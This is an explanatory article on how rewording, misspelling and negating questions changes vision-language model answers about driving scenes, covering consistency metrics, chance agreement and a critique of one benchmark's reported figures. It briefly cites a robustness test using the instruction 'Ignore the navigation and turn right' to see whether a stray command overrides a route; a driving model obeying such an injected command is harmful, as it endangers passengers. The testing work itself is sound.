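# How Rewording a Question Changes a Vision-Language Model's Answer About the Same Driving Scene

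## Asking a model questions about a road scene

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers ask these models questions about road scenes, and some developers build them into systems that steer a car. In both cases, someone must word the question, and most questions can be worded in several ways.

Take a photograph of a dark street at night. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, put questions such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" to six openly available models, and they add two paraphrases and one negated form to each question. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, as in "Should the driver switch the headlights on?" A negated question reverses it, as in "Should the driver not turn on the headlights?" For the dark street, a reliable model answers yes to the original, yes to the paraphrase and no to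 the negated form. For the same street at noon under a clear sky, it answers no, no and yes. (People do not always agree on what a bare "no" means after a negated question, which complicates the experiments on negation.)

### From an image and a question to an answer

Many current VLMs attach an image processor to a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open models, lists three modules: a vision encoder, a merger and a large language model. The vision encoder computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each small patch of the image. The merger compresses every two-by-two block of these vectors into one visual token, a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for text. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026),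 which describes the previous generation of the same family, the image vectors join the language model's context like any other token. The language model receives a single sequence of image and text vectors, computes a score for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *NuScenes-QA*, write the task as a choice of the most probable answer:

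*â* = arg max P(*a* | *S*, *Q*), over all answers *a* in the set *A*

Here *S* is the scene, *Q* the question and *A* the set of possible answers. The formula has no separate term for the question's meaning. *Q* is a string of tokens and a paraphrase *Q′* is a different string, so the model computes P(*a* | *S*, *Q′*) afresh. Training may bring the two sets of probabilities close together, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that they are equal. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 with one wording and 0.45 with the other, and "no" is the only alternative, the more probable answer changes from "yes" to "no". Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) give an example from an everyday photograph in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. The model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

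A model's answer can also change without any rewording, because language models often sample, meaning that they pick each token at random according to its probability. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives sampling as the ordinary reason why ChatGPT can answer the same question differently. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, treat the extreme case, random guessing, as a separate fault. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over four options is right about a quarter of the time and changes its answer from run to run, even if rewording has no effect on its probabilities.

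Greedy decoding removes the random draw by taking the token with the highest score at each step. Gangisetty and colleagues decoded greedily throughout, and Rosenfeld and colleagues turned sampling off unless they stated otherwise. Scores can still differ slightly because computers round numbers, and the rounding errors can vary with how the hardware groups its work. These differences can change which token is chosen when two tokens nearly tie. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same greedy output alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of eight the output differed from the 58th token on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that over 90% of one model's answers to mathematics problems diverged between configurations in a 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit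 format.

Gangisetty and colleagues used the same 16-bit format, but their models only had to answer yes or no, which allows far fewer near-ties than a long mathematical solution. A simple safeguard is to ask the model the unchanged question twice and count how often its answer changes.

### What the words are for

Language has several roles in driving research, and a change of wording matters differently in each.

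One use of questions about a road scene is to test the model. *Vision Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts these questions into perception, planning, and spatial, temporal and causal reasoning. The model doesn't control a vehicle during such a test, so a flipped answer affects only its score.

People can also question a model to find out why a vehicle acted as it did. In *LingoQA*, Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023) want driving systems to justify their actions in words, which they expect will build trust. The paper cites a 2020 survey in which 60% of participants said they would trust automated vehicles more if they better understood how the system worked. A passenger who asks "Why did we stop?" and then "What made us stop?" should hear the same reason both times.

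Developers also write prompts in advance. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that answers questions in sequence about which objects matter, what they may do next, which actions are safe, and how the car should move, and then outputs a path. The software adds earlier answers to later questions after the word "Context:". Passengers cannot reword these prompts, so the wording matters mainly while developers draft them. Poor wording in an early question can still affect later steps, because a wrong answer becomes part of their input.

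Passenger requests vary the most in wording. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and a verbal instruction, and outputs a trajectory or driving controls. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the design as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). The input *x* combines camera images and other sensor data, the car's speed and steering state, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". *F* is a VLM that fuses these into one internal representation. *H*, the action head, converts that representation into motion by writing the action out as text, computing points along a path, selecting one of several candidate paths, or refining a path step by step from random noise. In some designs the VLM only advises a separate planner. The instruction is part of *x* in all of these designs, so a passenger who rewords a request changes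 the driving system's input.

### Where the questions come from

Studies in this field often use the question sets DriveLM, NuScenes-QA and LingoQA. Sima and colleagues based DriveLM on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, and on CARLA, a driving simulator. Five experts designed question templates for the nuScenes part, and annotators supplied most of the answers by hand. A program produced the CARLA part by filling hand-written sentence templates with data from the simulator. NuScenes-QA has about 460,000 question-answer pairs. Qian and colleagues wrote 66 templates with slots for objects, attributes and positions, and a program filled the slots and worked out each answer from a graph of the labeled objects in the scene. LingoQA has about 420,000 pairs on four-second video clips. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rephrased or generated its training questions from people's descriptions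 of the drives, but people wrote the 500 test questions.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) continues the trend toward machine-written text in a newer dataset. The team had Google's Gemini models draft descriptions of unusual driving situations, had trained annotators verify them, and converted the results into more than 10 million question-answer pairs.

Some of these question sets already word the same question in two ways. NuScenes-QA has a template for "What is the moving thing to the front left of the stopped bus?" and another that begins "There is a" and ends "what is it?" Varied templates make a set less repetitive, but they show whether a model treats two wordings alike only if someone asks both about the same scene. Gangisetty and colleagues compare their benchmark with five related ones, including DriveLM, and list only their own as testing paraphrases.

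### Kinds of rewording

The table applies the common kinds of rewording to the headlights question.

| Rewording | Illustration | Should the right answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Should the driver switch the headlights on?" | Yes |
| Misspelling | "Shoud the driver turn on the headlihgts?" | Yes, if a reader can still recover the question |
| Translation | "Le conducteur doit-il allumer les phares ?" | Yes |
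| Reordered options | "A: off, B: on" instead of "A: on, B: off" | Yes, but its letter changes |
| Vaguer wording | "Should the driver do something about the lights?" | Only if the scene supplies the missing detail |
| Negation | "Should the driver not turn on the headlights?" | No, it reverses |

When Chang and colleagues shuffle the answer options, they match each letter to its original content before comparing answers. Otherwise, a model that correctly switched from A to B would look inconsistent. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a language model to translate questions into 11 languages and to add a request, in each language, to answer in English. Their translated questions therefore differ from the originals by an extra sentence as well as by language.

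Instructions to a car vary in the same ways. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) starts from "Proceed ahead and make a left turn," paraphrases it as "Just up ahead, take a left," and includes misspelled versions such as "turm left at the junciton." It also includes "Ignore the navigation and turn right," which contradicts the route and tests whether a stray command can override it. A change in behavior after that instruction is not evidence of sensitivity to paraphrasing.

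### Writing a paraphrase and checking it

People can write the new wordings. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) had annotators rephrase 40,504 questions about everyday photographs. The annotators saw each question with its correct answer and reworded it so that the answer stayed the same. Annotators then compared each rephrasing with the original and rejected it if the plausible answers differed or the grammar was wrong. They rejected 1,320 of 121,512 rephrasings (about 1%), which were then rephrased again. This second check is necessary because questions with different meanings can have the same answer. For example, the correct answer to both "Is the car red?" and "Is the car parked?" can be yes for the same photograph.

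Rewording instructions with templates takes fewer resources, and anyone can reproduce it. Hamid and colleagues classify the maneuver in the original instruction, draw eight templates for each kind of rewording, and apply them. For paraphrases and misspellings, their program then checks that the new sentence still expresses the same maneuver. This check catches a left turn that has become a right turn, but it doesn't detect sentences that sound unlike anything a passenger would say.

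A language model can produce more varied wordings. Rosenfeld and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to write ten versions of each question, all with the same meaning as the original. This adds a second source of error, because if the rewording changes the meaning, a different answer from the model under test may be correct. Gangisetty and colleagues do not explain in their main text how they wrote or checked their paraphrases, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the observed flips came from faulty paraphrases.

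Another option for instructions is to define sameness by the result. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives each passenger request three wordings and one success criterion that a program can check. The request "Park in space B204" succeeds if the car stops inside that space at a valid angle and stays there long enough, whichever wording the model received. The criterion defines what the designers mean by all three wordings. Passengers might understand some of them differently, though that is unlikely with a numbered parking space.

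### Hard cases

A true paraphrase has the same correct answer as the original question in every scene, but some questions that look equivalent do not. For a driver at a junction, the answer to both "Is it safe to enter?" and "Should the driver enter?" is yes when the light is green and the road is clear, and no when a pedestrian is in the way. At an empty crossroads with a red light, the answers can differ, because entering might endanger nobody but the driver should still wait.

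Gangisetty and colleagues compute the correct answer to each question with a fixed rule that uses the image's labels, such as the weather, the traffic lights and the positions of objects. This suggests treating two such questions as paraphrases if the same rule works for both. A rule for "should" has to use the traffic light label, while a rule for "safe", in the narrow sense, needs only the labels for other road users. The answer "safe, but should not enter" at the empty crossroads therefore reflects a real difference between the questions, and a benchmark that treated them as paraphrases would penalize a model for giving it. People who take "safe" to include obeying the signal will disagree, which is a good reason to leave the pair out of a consistency test. Similarly, "Does the driver need headlights?" is close to the headlights question but not a paraphrase of it, because at dusk a driver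 may see well enough without headlights but should still turn them on.

Vaguer wording raises a different problem, because it can remove information the model needs. Hamid and colleagues change their left-turn instruction to "Make a turn up ahead" and class the result as preserving the goal, although a right turn would also satisfy the new wording. Their program cannot identify the maneuver in a sentence that names no direction, so they exempt vague wordings from the check on meaning, and they draw them from one bank of templates for all maneuvers. If the only available turn is to the left, the scene makes the direction clear. At a crossroads it does not, and a car that turns right has followed the instruction but left the route on which the test scores it. A lower score after such an instruction may reflect the missing information as much as the model's handling of language.

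## How consistency across wordings is scored

Researchers ask a model the same question in several wordings about each of several scenes, which produces a grid of answers. They summarize the grid in one or two percentages, but two reasonable formulas can rank the same models in opposite orders.

In an invented example, five photographs each come with three wordings of the headlights question: "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" (W1), "Should the driver switch the headlights on?" (W2) and "Should the driver put the headlights on?" (W3). The correct answer is yes for the first three scenes and no for the other two. Model A answers yes every time. Model B gets two of its 15 answers wrong, one in scene 3 and one in scene 5.

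| Scene | Correct answer | Model A (W1, W2, W3) | Model B (W1, W2, W3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| 2 | yes | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| 3 | yes | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, yes |
| 4 | no | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no |
| 5 | no | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, no |

### Agreement between answers

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of wordings that have the same answer. If *n*ₐ of the *n* wordings have answer *a*, the agreement for one scene is:

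agreement = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)], with the sum over all answers *a*

A model's score is the average over scenes. Model A scores 100%. Model B's answers agree fully in scenes 1, 2 and 4, but in scenes 3 and 5 only one pair in three matches, so it scores (3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 5 = 73.3%.

A stricter measure is the share of questions with identical answers in every wording:

identical share = scenes with only one distinct answer / all scenes

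Model A again scores 100%, and Model B scores 60%. This measure gives the same score to one odd answer among ten wordings as to a split of five against five. Pairwise agreement gives the first case 80% and the second 44%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use answer entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₐ log *p*ₐ

Here *p*ₐ is the share of wordings with answer *a*. Entropy is zero when all the answers match, and the paper calls such a question stable. With logarithms to base 2, Model B's entropy is 0.92 bits in scenes 3 and 5 and zero elsewhere, for an average of 0.37. The answers to three wordings of a yes-or-no question can only match or split two to one, so all three measures carry the same information here. They differ when there are more wordings or more possible answers.

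Measures with similar names can give different numbers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-only models, computes 1 − Σ *p*ₐ², the probability that two randomly drawn wordings have different labels. The draw can pick the same wording twice, and a wording always agrees with itself, so Model B's agreement (1 minus this probability) is 82.2% rather than 73.3%.

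In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) count distinct answers instead. Their score is 1 − (*u* − 1)/*m*, where *u* is the number of distinct answers among *m* answers. Its minimum is 1/*m*, when every answer is different, although they give it as 0. For a yes-or-no question in four wordings, the score cannot fall below 0.75. Reading a score of 0.85 as meaning that 85% of the answers matched will therefore overrate the model.

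### Flips from an original wording

A flip rate compares each paraphrase with one original wording. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines two versions:

question-level flip rate = questions with at least one flip / all questions

pair-level flip rate = original-paraphrase pairs with different answers / all such pairs

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question with four paraphrases, one of which changes the answer. This question contributes 100% to the first rate and 25% to the second.

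If W1 is the original wording, Model B has a question-level flip rate of 40% and a pair-level rate of 30%. One of the two paraphrases flips the answer in scene 3, and both do in scene 5, where they share an answer that differs from the original's. If W3 is the original, the question-level rate is still 40% but the pair-level rate drops to 20%, even though the model's answers are the same.

The question-level rate also rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer, about 10% of questions have at least one flip with two paraphrases, and about 40% do with ten. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap when they altered images instead of words. For one model, 7% of the altered versions changed the answer, but 36% of the images had at least one version that did. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of paraphrases are therefore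 comparable only if they count pairs.

*PSF-Med* (2026), another study of medical models, justifies using an original wording by noting that clinical protocols often contain a standard question. On 500 questions, its flip rate correlated with the rate of disagreement among all pairs of wordings (*r* = 0.94), and both measures ranked the models in the same order. In driving, a developer's fixed prompt is a natural choice for the original, but passengers' requests have no standard wording, so pairwise agreement suits them better.

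### Changes in probability

A flip records only whether the top answer changed. Chang and colleagues also define the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after a change to the text:

TV = ½ Σ |P(*k* | *x*) − P(*k* | *x′*)|, with the sum over all answers *k*

Here *x* is the original input and *x′* the changed one. For a yes-or-no question, TV is the size of the change in the probability of "yes". Flip rates miss some large changes in this probability and count some small ones. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when W2 replaces W1, the answer stays yes and there is no flip, but TV is 0.35. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the answer, although TV is only 0.04.

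The medical study with the two flip rates measures the shift as a change in log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no). This margin gives more weight to changes in probability near 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, a fall in *p*(yes) from 0.999 to 0.99 changes it by 2.3, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 changes it by 2.5. TV is easier to interpret for readers who want to know how often an answer would change. Both measures require the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not reveal. Chang and colleagues consider comparing full distributions impractical and test with repeated and altered questions instead.

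### Consistency and correctness together

None of the measures so far uses the correct answers. Mean accuracy and strict accuracy do. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers wording *j* of scene *i* correctly and 0 if it does not, with *N* scenes and *n* wordings:

mean accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*n*) Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ

strict accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ₁ × *c*ᵢ₂ × … × *c*ᵢₙ)

The product is 1 only when the model answers every wording of the question correctly. Model A's mean accuracy is 60% (9/15) and Model B's is 86.7% (13/15). Both have a strict accuracy of 60%, even though Model A gets every wording wrong in the two scenes it fails, while Model B gets only one wording wrong in each of its two. A driver who asks a single question in a randomly chosen wording is much more likely to get a correct answer from Model B.

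Comparing the accuracy of two wordings is a poor substitute for these measures, because a model can be equally accurate with both and still make mistakes in different scenes. Model B is right in 80% of scenes with W1 and in 80% with W2, but its answers to the two wordings differ in two of the five scenes. Faghih and colleagues observed the same effect in a real model. On the factual benchmark TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on the original questions as by majority vote across wordings, but the grade of the original answer differed from the majority's for 23% of the questions.

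Faghih and colleagues also report how often a model is right for at least one wording, which they interpret as an upper bound on its knowledge. They argue that a model is unlikely to guess the correct answer to an open-ended question, such as the name of a city. This argument fails for yes-or-no questions, because a model that guesses randomly and independently on each of three wordings has a 7/8 chance of being right at least once.

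### The consensus score

Research on everyday photographs combined consistency and correctness before today's driving VLMs existed. Shah and colleagues released their human rephrasings, three per question, as the VQA-Rephrasings dataset in 2019 and introduced a consensus score to go with it. For a group of *n* wordings of one question, the score looks at every subset of *k* wordings:

CS(*k*) = number of subsets of size *k* with only correct answers / number of subsets of size *k*

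An answer counts as correct if it earns any credit under the benchmark's usual scoring. Averaged over questions, CS(1) is mean accuracy by that lenient standard, and CS(*n*) is strict accuracy. The values in between show how quickly the score falls as *k* increases. In the headlights example, Model A scores 60% at *k* = 1, 2 and 3, while Model B scores 86.7%, 73.3% and 60%.

MUTAN, one of the models Shah and colleagues tested, fell from 56.7% at *k* = 1 to 32.8% at *k* = 4. It would have stayed at 56.7% if it had been perfectly consistent, and dropped to about 10% if its result on each wording had been an independent draw with the same chance of success. Its score fell between these two values, so its success depended on both the wording and the question. Pythia, whose ensemble version won the 2018 VQA Challenge, scored 39.5% at *k* = 4.

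*Contrast and Classify* (2020) used the consensus score and kept VQA-Rephrasings out of training so that the test would still contain unfamiliar wordings. Work on text-only models focused on whether a model's answers agree with each other. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual statements that experts paraphrased and checked. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) summarizes ParaRel's principle as requiring that a model's answer stay the same when the query is paraphrased, so a model can be consistent even if its answer is wrong.

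Scoring consistency separately from accuracy lets researchers study how the two relate. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) plots one against the other. In *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage pour la tâche de question-réponse*, Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh compared answers to science questions with answers to rephrased versions. The model LLaVA was right about 95% of the time on questions it answered consistently and 57% of the time on the others. Correct answers to questions it answered inconsistently still count toward its average accuracy.

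The table gives the results for the headlights example, with W1 as the original wording for the flip rates.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 100% | 73.3% | Whether the answers are right |
| Identical share | 100% | 60% | Whether one wording or many disagree |
| Question-level flip rate | 0% | 40% | How many paraphrases flip the answer |
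| Pair-level flip rate | 0% | 30% | Whether the original or the paraphrase is at fault |
| Mean answer entropy | 0 bits | 0.37 bits | Which answer is more common, and whether it is right |
| Mean accuracy | 60% | 86.7% | Whether mistakes follow the scene or the wording |
| Strict accuracy | 60% | 60% | Whether a failed scene has one mistake or several |

### Agreement by chance

Model A reaches perfect agreement without using the image. Less extreme biases also raise agreement. Suppose a model ignores both the scene and the wording and answers yes at random with probability *p*. Two of its answers are both yes with probability *p*² and both no with probability (1 − *p*)², so:

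chance agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If a model answers yes half the time (*p* = 0.5), chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%. If it answers yes nine times in ten (*p* = 0.9), chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. An agreement of 80% is therefore well above chance for the first model but slightly below chance for the second. Model B answers yes in 9 of 15 cases, so its chance agreement is 52%, and its actual agreement is 73.3%.

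A common correction divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For Model B this gives (0.733 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.44. For Model A it gives 0/0, which is undefined. This is appropriate because a model that never varies its answer provides no evidence about whether it understands paraphrases.

If "yes" is correct in 90% of the scenes, a perfect model answers yes 90% of the time, so a high rate of yes is not always a bias. Gangisetty and colleagues therefore report an affirmation gap, which is accuracy where the correct answer is yes minus accuracy where it is no. Model A's gap is 100 percentage points, and Model B's is about 6.

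SmolVLM 2.2B, one of the models they tested, leaned the other way. On questions about bad weather it was right 43.8% of the time when the answer was yes and 85.8% when it was no, a gap of −42 points. Combined with its overall accuracy, these figures imply that it answered yes about 28% of the time, which makes chance agreement about 60%. Its paraphrase consistency of 78.5% looks less impressive beside that number than beside 50%. (The paper leaves its consistency formula to a supplement, so this comparison assumes that the score resembles pairwise agreement.)

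Even this calculation can understate how consistent a model can be without using the image, because it pools different questions. For example, a model might always answer yes about headlights and no about overtaking. If the two questions are equally common, *p* is 0.5 and chance agreement is 50%, but the model agrees with itself 100% of the time. A careful evaluation calculates *p* separately for each question and uses scenes with different correct answers. It can also pair each question with its opposite, since a model that always answers yes must get one of the two wrong.

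Bias and inconsistency can occur separately, so a single score cannot represent both. De Araújo, Maia and Pedrini (2025), in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position*, tested small VLMs with many variations of simple questions. They fault MobileVLM-V2 for frequent disagreement between its answers and TinyGPT-V for leaning toward "yes".

### Comparing answers in free text

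A program can check whether two yes-or-no answers match, but free-text answers such as "Slow down for the cyclist" and "Reduce speed, as there is a bike ahead" are harder to compare. *Cross-Stage Coherence in Hierarchical Driving VQA* (Jain, Markgraf and Stähler, 2026) applies three automatic methods to free-text answers about driving scenes. It compares a model's description of a scene with its predictions and plans, but the methods work the same way on answers to paraphrased questions.

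Word overlap is the simplest. Jain and colleagues keep words of more than three letters, remove very common ones, and calculate:

overlap = terms that appear in both answers / terms in the first answer

"Stop" and "Brake to a halt" have a word overlap of zero despite their similar meaning. "The cyclist is left of the bus" and "The bus is left of the cyclist" use the same words to describe opposite arrangements. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare short runs of words as well as single words, which helps somewhat with word order, but Chang and colleagues note that such measures still handle spatial relations poorly. Length also affects overlap. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, one training method cut the average prediction from 26 tokens to 8, which lowered the overlap regardless of meaning.

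Their second method uses rules to extract facts, such as the color of a traffic light or the car's planned action, and checks for conflicts, such as a plan to maintain speed at a red light. The rules miss anything their designers didn't anticipate. They were written for English, so they failed when the retrained model gave some answers in Chinese. They can also score a plan that lists both "brake to a stop" and "keep going at the same speed" above a clear plan that lacks an expected keyword.

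An entailment classifier is a model trained to classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Jain and colleagues use one mainly because it can recognize similar meanings across different wordings and, in their case, different languages. When a question is paraphrased, a sensible test is whether each answer implies the other. This test may reject two answers that lead to the same action if one is more detailed. For example, "Slow down for the cyclist" implies "Slow down", but not the reverse. The classifier also receives only the text, but whether "there are pedestrians on the sidewalk" conflicts with "keep going at the same speed" depends on where the pedestrians are and which way they are walking.

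The last option is to use a language model as a judge. Chang and colleagues showed GPT-4o the image and had it rate answers from 1 to 10. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) includes a written verdict in which the judge credits an answer for identifying some objects and faults it for their positions and motion. Such ratings measure how good each answer is, not whether two answers agree. Two answers can both earn a 5 even if one names the right objects but misplaces them and the other gets the places right but names the wrong objects. To measure consistency, the judge should see both answers and decide whether they mean the same thing.

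Judges also make mistakes, and a judge that is sensitive to wording could report a disagreement where none exists. Faghih and colleagues reduced this risk by using four judges and keeping the judging instructions the same for every paraphrase. They accepted a label only if at least three judges agreed, including both of the stronger ones. However, their labels for factual questions are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so two different wrong answers count as consistent. For mathematics problems, they also ran a second analysis that treats each wrong number as a separate answer.

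### Unclear answers

A model asked for a yes or no can still answer "It depends on the visibility." Gangisetty and colleagues look for "yes" or "no" at the start of the response, then for keywords in the first sentence, and exclude responses that remain unclear. Keyword searches can misclassify an answer such as "There is no reason to leave them off", which contains "no" but means yes.

Excluding unclear answers can make a model look much better. Suppose Model B had answered "It depends" in the two places where it was wrong. If those answers are excluded, it scores 100% on both measures, because all 13 remaining answers are correct and every remaining pair agrees. If "It depends" counts as a third answer, agreement and mean accuracy are still 73.3% and 86.7%. Counting unclear answers is closer to what a user would experience, since a driver who gets advice in one wording and an evasion in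 another has received inconsistent help. Faghih and colleagues do this for factual questions with their "not attempted" label. A study that excludes unclear answers should at least report how many there were for each wording.

### Repeated runs as a control

A model that samples its answers may answer the same question differently each time. To measure this baseline disagreement, researchers can ask the unchanged question as many times as there are wordings and calculate the same consistency measure on the repeats. Only disagreement beyond this baseline is evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

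Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.8 with W1 and 0.6 with W2. Two runs of W1 agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and two runs of W2 with probability 52%, for an average of 60%. A run of W1 and a run of W2 agree with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. The rewording adds only four percentage points of disagreement, even though it changes the probability of "yes" by 20 points. In general, the extra disagreement for a yes-or-no question is the square of the total variation distance, so a small study that samples answers can easily miss a real effect.

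Greedy decoding removes most of this noise, but in this example the model would answer "yes" to both wordings, so the effect would not show up. With enough runs, repeated sampling can reveal the shift by estimating the probability of "yes" for each wording.

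## Paraphrased and negated yes-or-no questions

The six models that Gangisetty and colleagues tested usually gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about weather, but most did badly on negated ones. The results for questions about junctions are harder to interpret.

### Images, questions and labels

The benchmark contains 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no question-answer pairs. BDD100K, a public driving dataset, supplies 248 of the images. Of these, 108 show rain, fog, snow, darkness or clear daylight, and 140 show junctions. Another 72 images are copies of clear scenes with artificial bad weather added. The remaining 200 are front-camera frames of intersections from nuScenes.

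The rules that compute the correct answers use a single annotation for some questions and combine several for others. For the nuScenes frames, they classify an object as left, right or ahead by its position in the image. Anyone can reproduce these labels, but drivers may disagree with the rules, for example about whether to overtake in light rain, which affects accuracy but not consistency.

The questions mostly ask for a driver's judgment, and the correct answer varies between similar-looking scenes. A model therefore cannot do well just by linking each kind of weather to one answer. (The team also asked every question with a blank image, a test related to the finding in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* that models often give plausible answers when the image is missing.)

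The table gives the results in percent. The junction columns cover the nuScenes frames, and the number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Weather: accuracy | Weather: paraphrase consistency | Weather: negation accuracy | Junctions: accuracy | Junctions: paraphrase consistency | Junctions: negation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 80.0 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 61.1 | 54.0 |
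| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 78.5 | 43.2 | 72.1 | 56.2 | 50.3 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 80.9 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 57.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 86.8 | 73.4 | 78.8 | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 87.1 | 52.2 | 72.1 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | 80.0 | 44.2 | 71.8 | 57.8 | 40.6 |

Models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. On the weather questions, InternVL3 was right 85.8% of the time when the answer was yes and 67.4% when it was no, while LLaVA-OV did slightly better on the "no" questions. Moondream's low accuracy on the nuScenes questions comes from a strong bias toward "yes". It was right 92.3% of the time when the answer was yes and 14.2% when it was no.

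All six models were more accurate on night scenes than on clear daytime scenes. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate darkness with the answer "yes", which is often correct at night. That could explain why Moondream scored 80.2% at night and 36.6% on clear days, but not why SmolVLM, which tended to answer "no" to the weather questions, also scored higher at night (79.6%) than on clear days (69.4%). Darkness may also be easier to recognize than light rain or fog.

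On the BDD100K junction scenes, accuracy ranged from 63.7% for Moondream to 80.2% for InternVL3. The models differed most on questions about hazards, where InternVL3 scored 80.9%, Qwen2.5-VL 56.6% and Moondream 34.0%.

### Consistency across paraphrases

The six models' paraphrase consistency on the weather questions ranged from 78.5% to 87.1%. This is well above the 50% to 60% agreement expected by chance, given how often the models answered yes. On the nuScenes questions, consistency was only 55.3% to 61.1%, and the comparison with chance gives a different result.

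SmolVLM's accuracy on these questions was 41.3% where the answer was yes, 83.5% where it was no, and 72.1% overall. These three figures are compatible only if "yes" was correct for about 27% of the questions. SmolVLM then answered yes to 41.3% of that 27% and, wrongly, to 16.5% of the other 73%, which makes about 23% of all questions. Chance agreement is 0.23² + 0.77², or about 64%. SmolVLM's reported consistency is 56.2%. The same calculation for the other models gives:

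| Model | Implied share of "yes" answers | Chance agreement | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream | 88% | 78% | 61.1% |
| SmolVLM | 23% | 64% | 56.2% |
| PaliGemma | 32% | 57% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22% | 66% | 55.3% |
| InternVL3 | 34% | 55% | 57.9% |
| LLaVA-OV | 34% | 55% | 57.8% |

Three models score below chance and three score barely above it. If the score is pairwise agreement, a model whose answers didn't depend on the scene or the wording would have matched or beaten most of them.

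It probably is not, at least not in a simple form. Moondream answered no to about 12% of the questions. If that rate were the same for each wording, two wordings could disagree on at most about 25% of the questions, and only if their "no" answers never coincided. Agreement would then be at least 75%, but the reported figure is 61.1%.

Several explanations are possible. The paraphrases may have changed how often Moondream said yes. The score may count unclear answers as inconsistent, and Gangisetty and colleagues note that Moondream gave many. Or the score may be the stricter identical share. With three wordings, chance on that measure is *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the share of "yes" answers. This is about 47% for SmolVLM, so its 56.2% would be above chance.

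The same number can therefore mean that SmolVLM did better or worse than chance, depending on a definition that the main text leaves to a supplement. Without that definition, readers cannot safely compare these scores with consistency scores from other studies, or read 56.2% as the probability that a paraphrase gets the same answer. The missing definition matters less for the weather questions, because those scores are above chance on either measure.

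Whichever formula is used, every model was less consistent on the nuScenes questions than on the weather questions, by 19 to 32 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the two most consistent models on weather, fell the most. Because all six models did worse, the cause may lie in the questions themselves. Spatial questions are easy to paraphrase badly. To give an example that is not from the benchmark, "Is there a car on the left?" and "Is there a car in the left lane?" look similar, but their answers differ if the only car on the left is parked at the edge of the road. The models may also be worse at spatial questions and closer to a tie between yes and no, so a small change in wording flips the answer. Having people check a sample of the paraphrases would help separate these explanations.

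Gangisetty and colleagues conclude from the weather results that the models are "not generally sensitive to wording changes" but have a specific problem with negation. The nuScenes results do not support the first claim. Some comments in their table for these questions are also wrong. They label InternVL3's paraphrase result of 57.9% the best, although Moondream scored 61.1%. They also call Qwen2.5-VL the weakest model on questions where the answer is yes, at 51.3%, although SmolVLM scored 41.3%.

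### Changing the weather instead of the words

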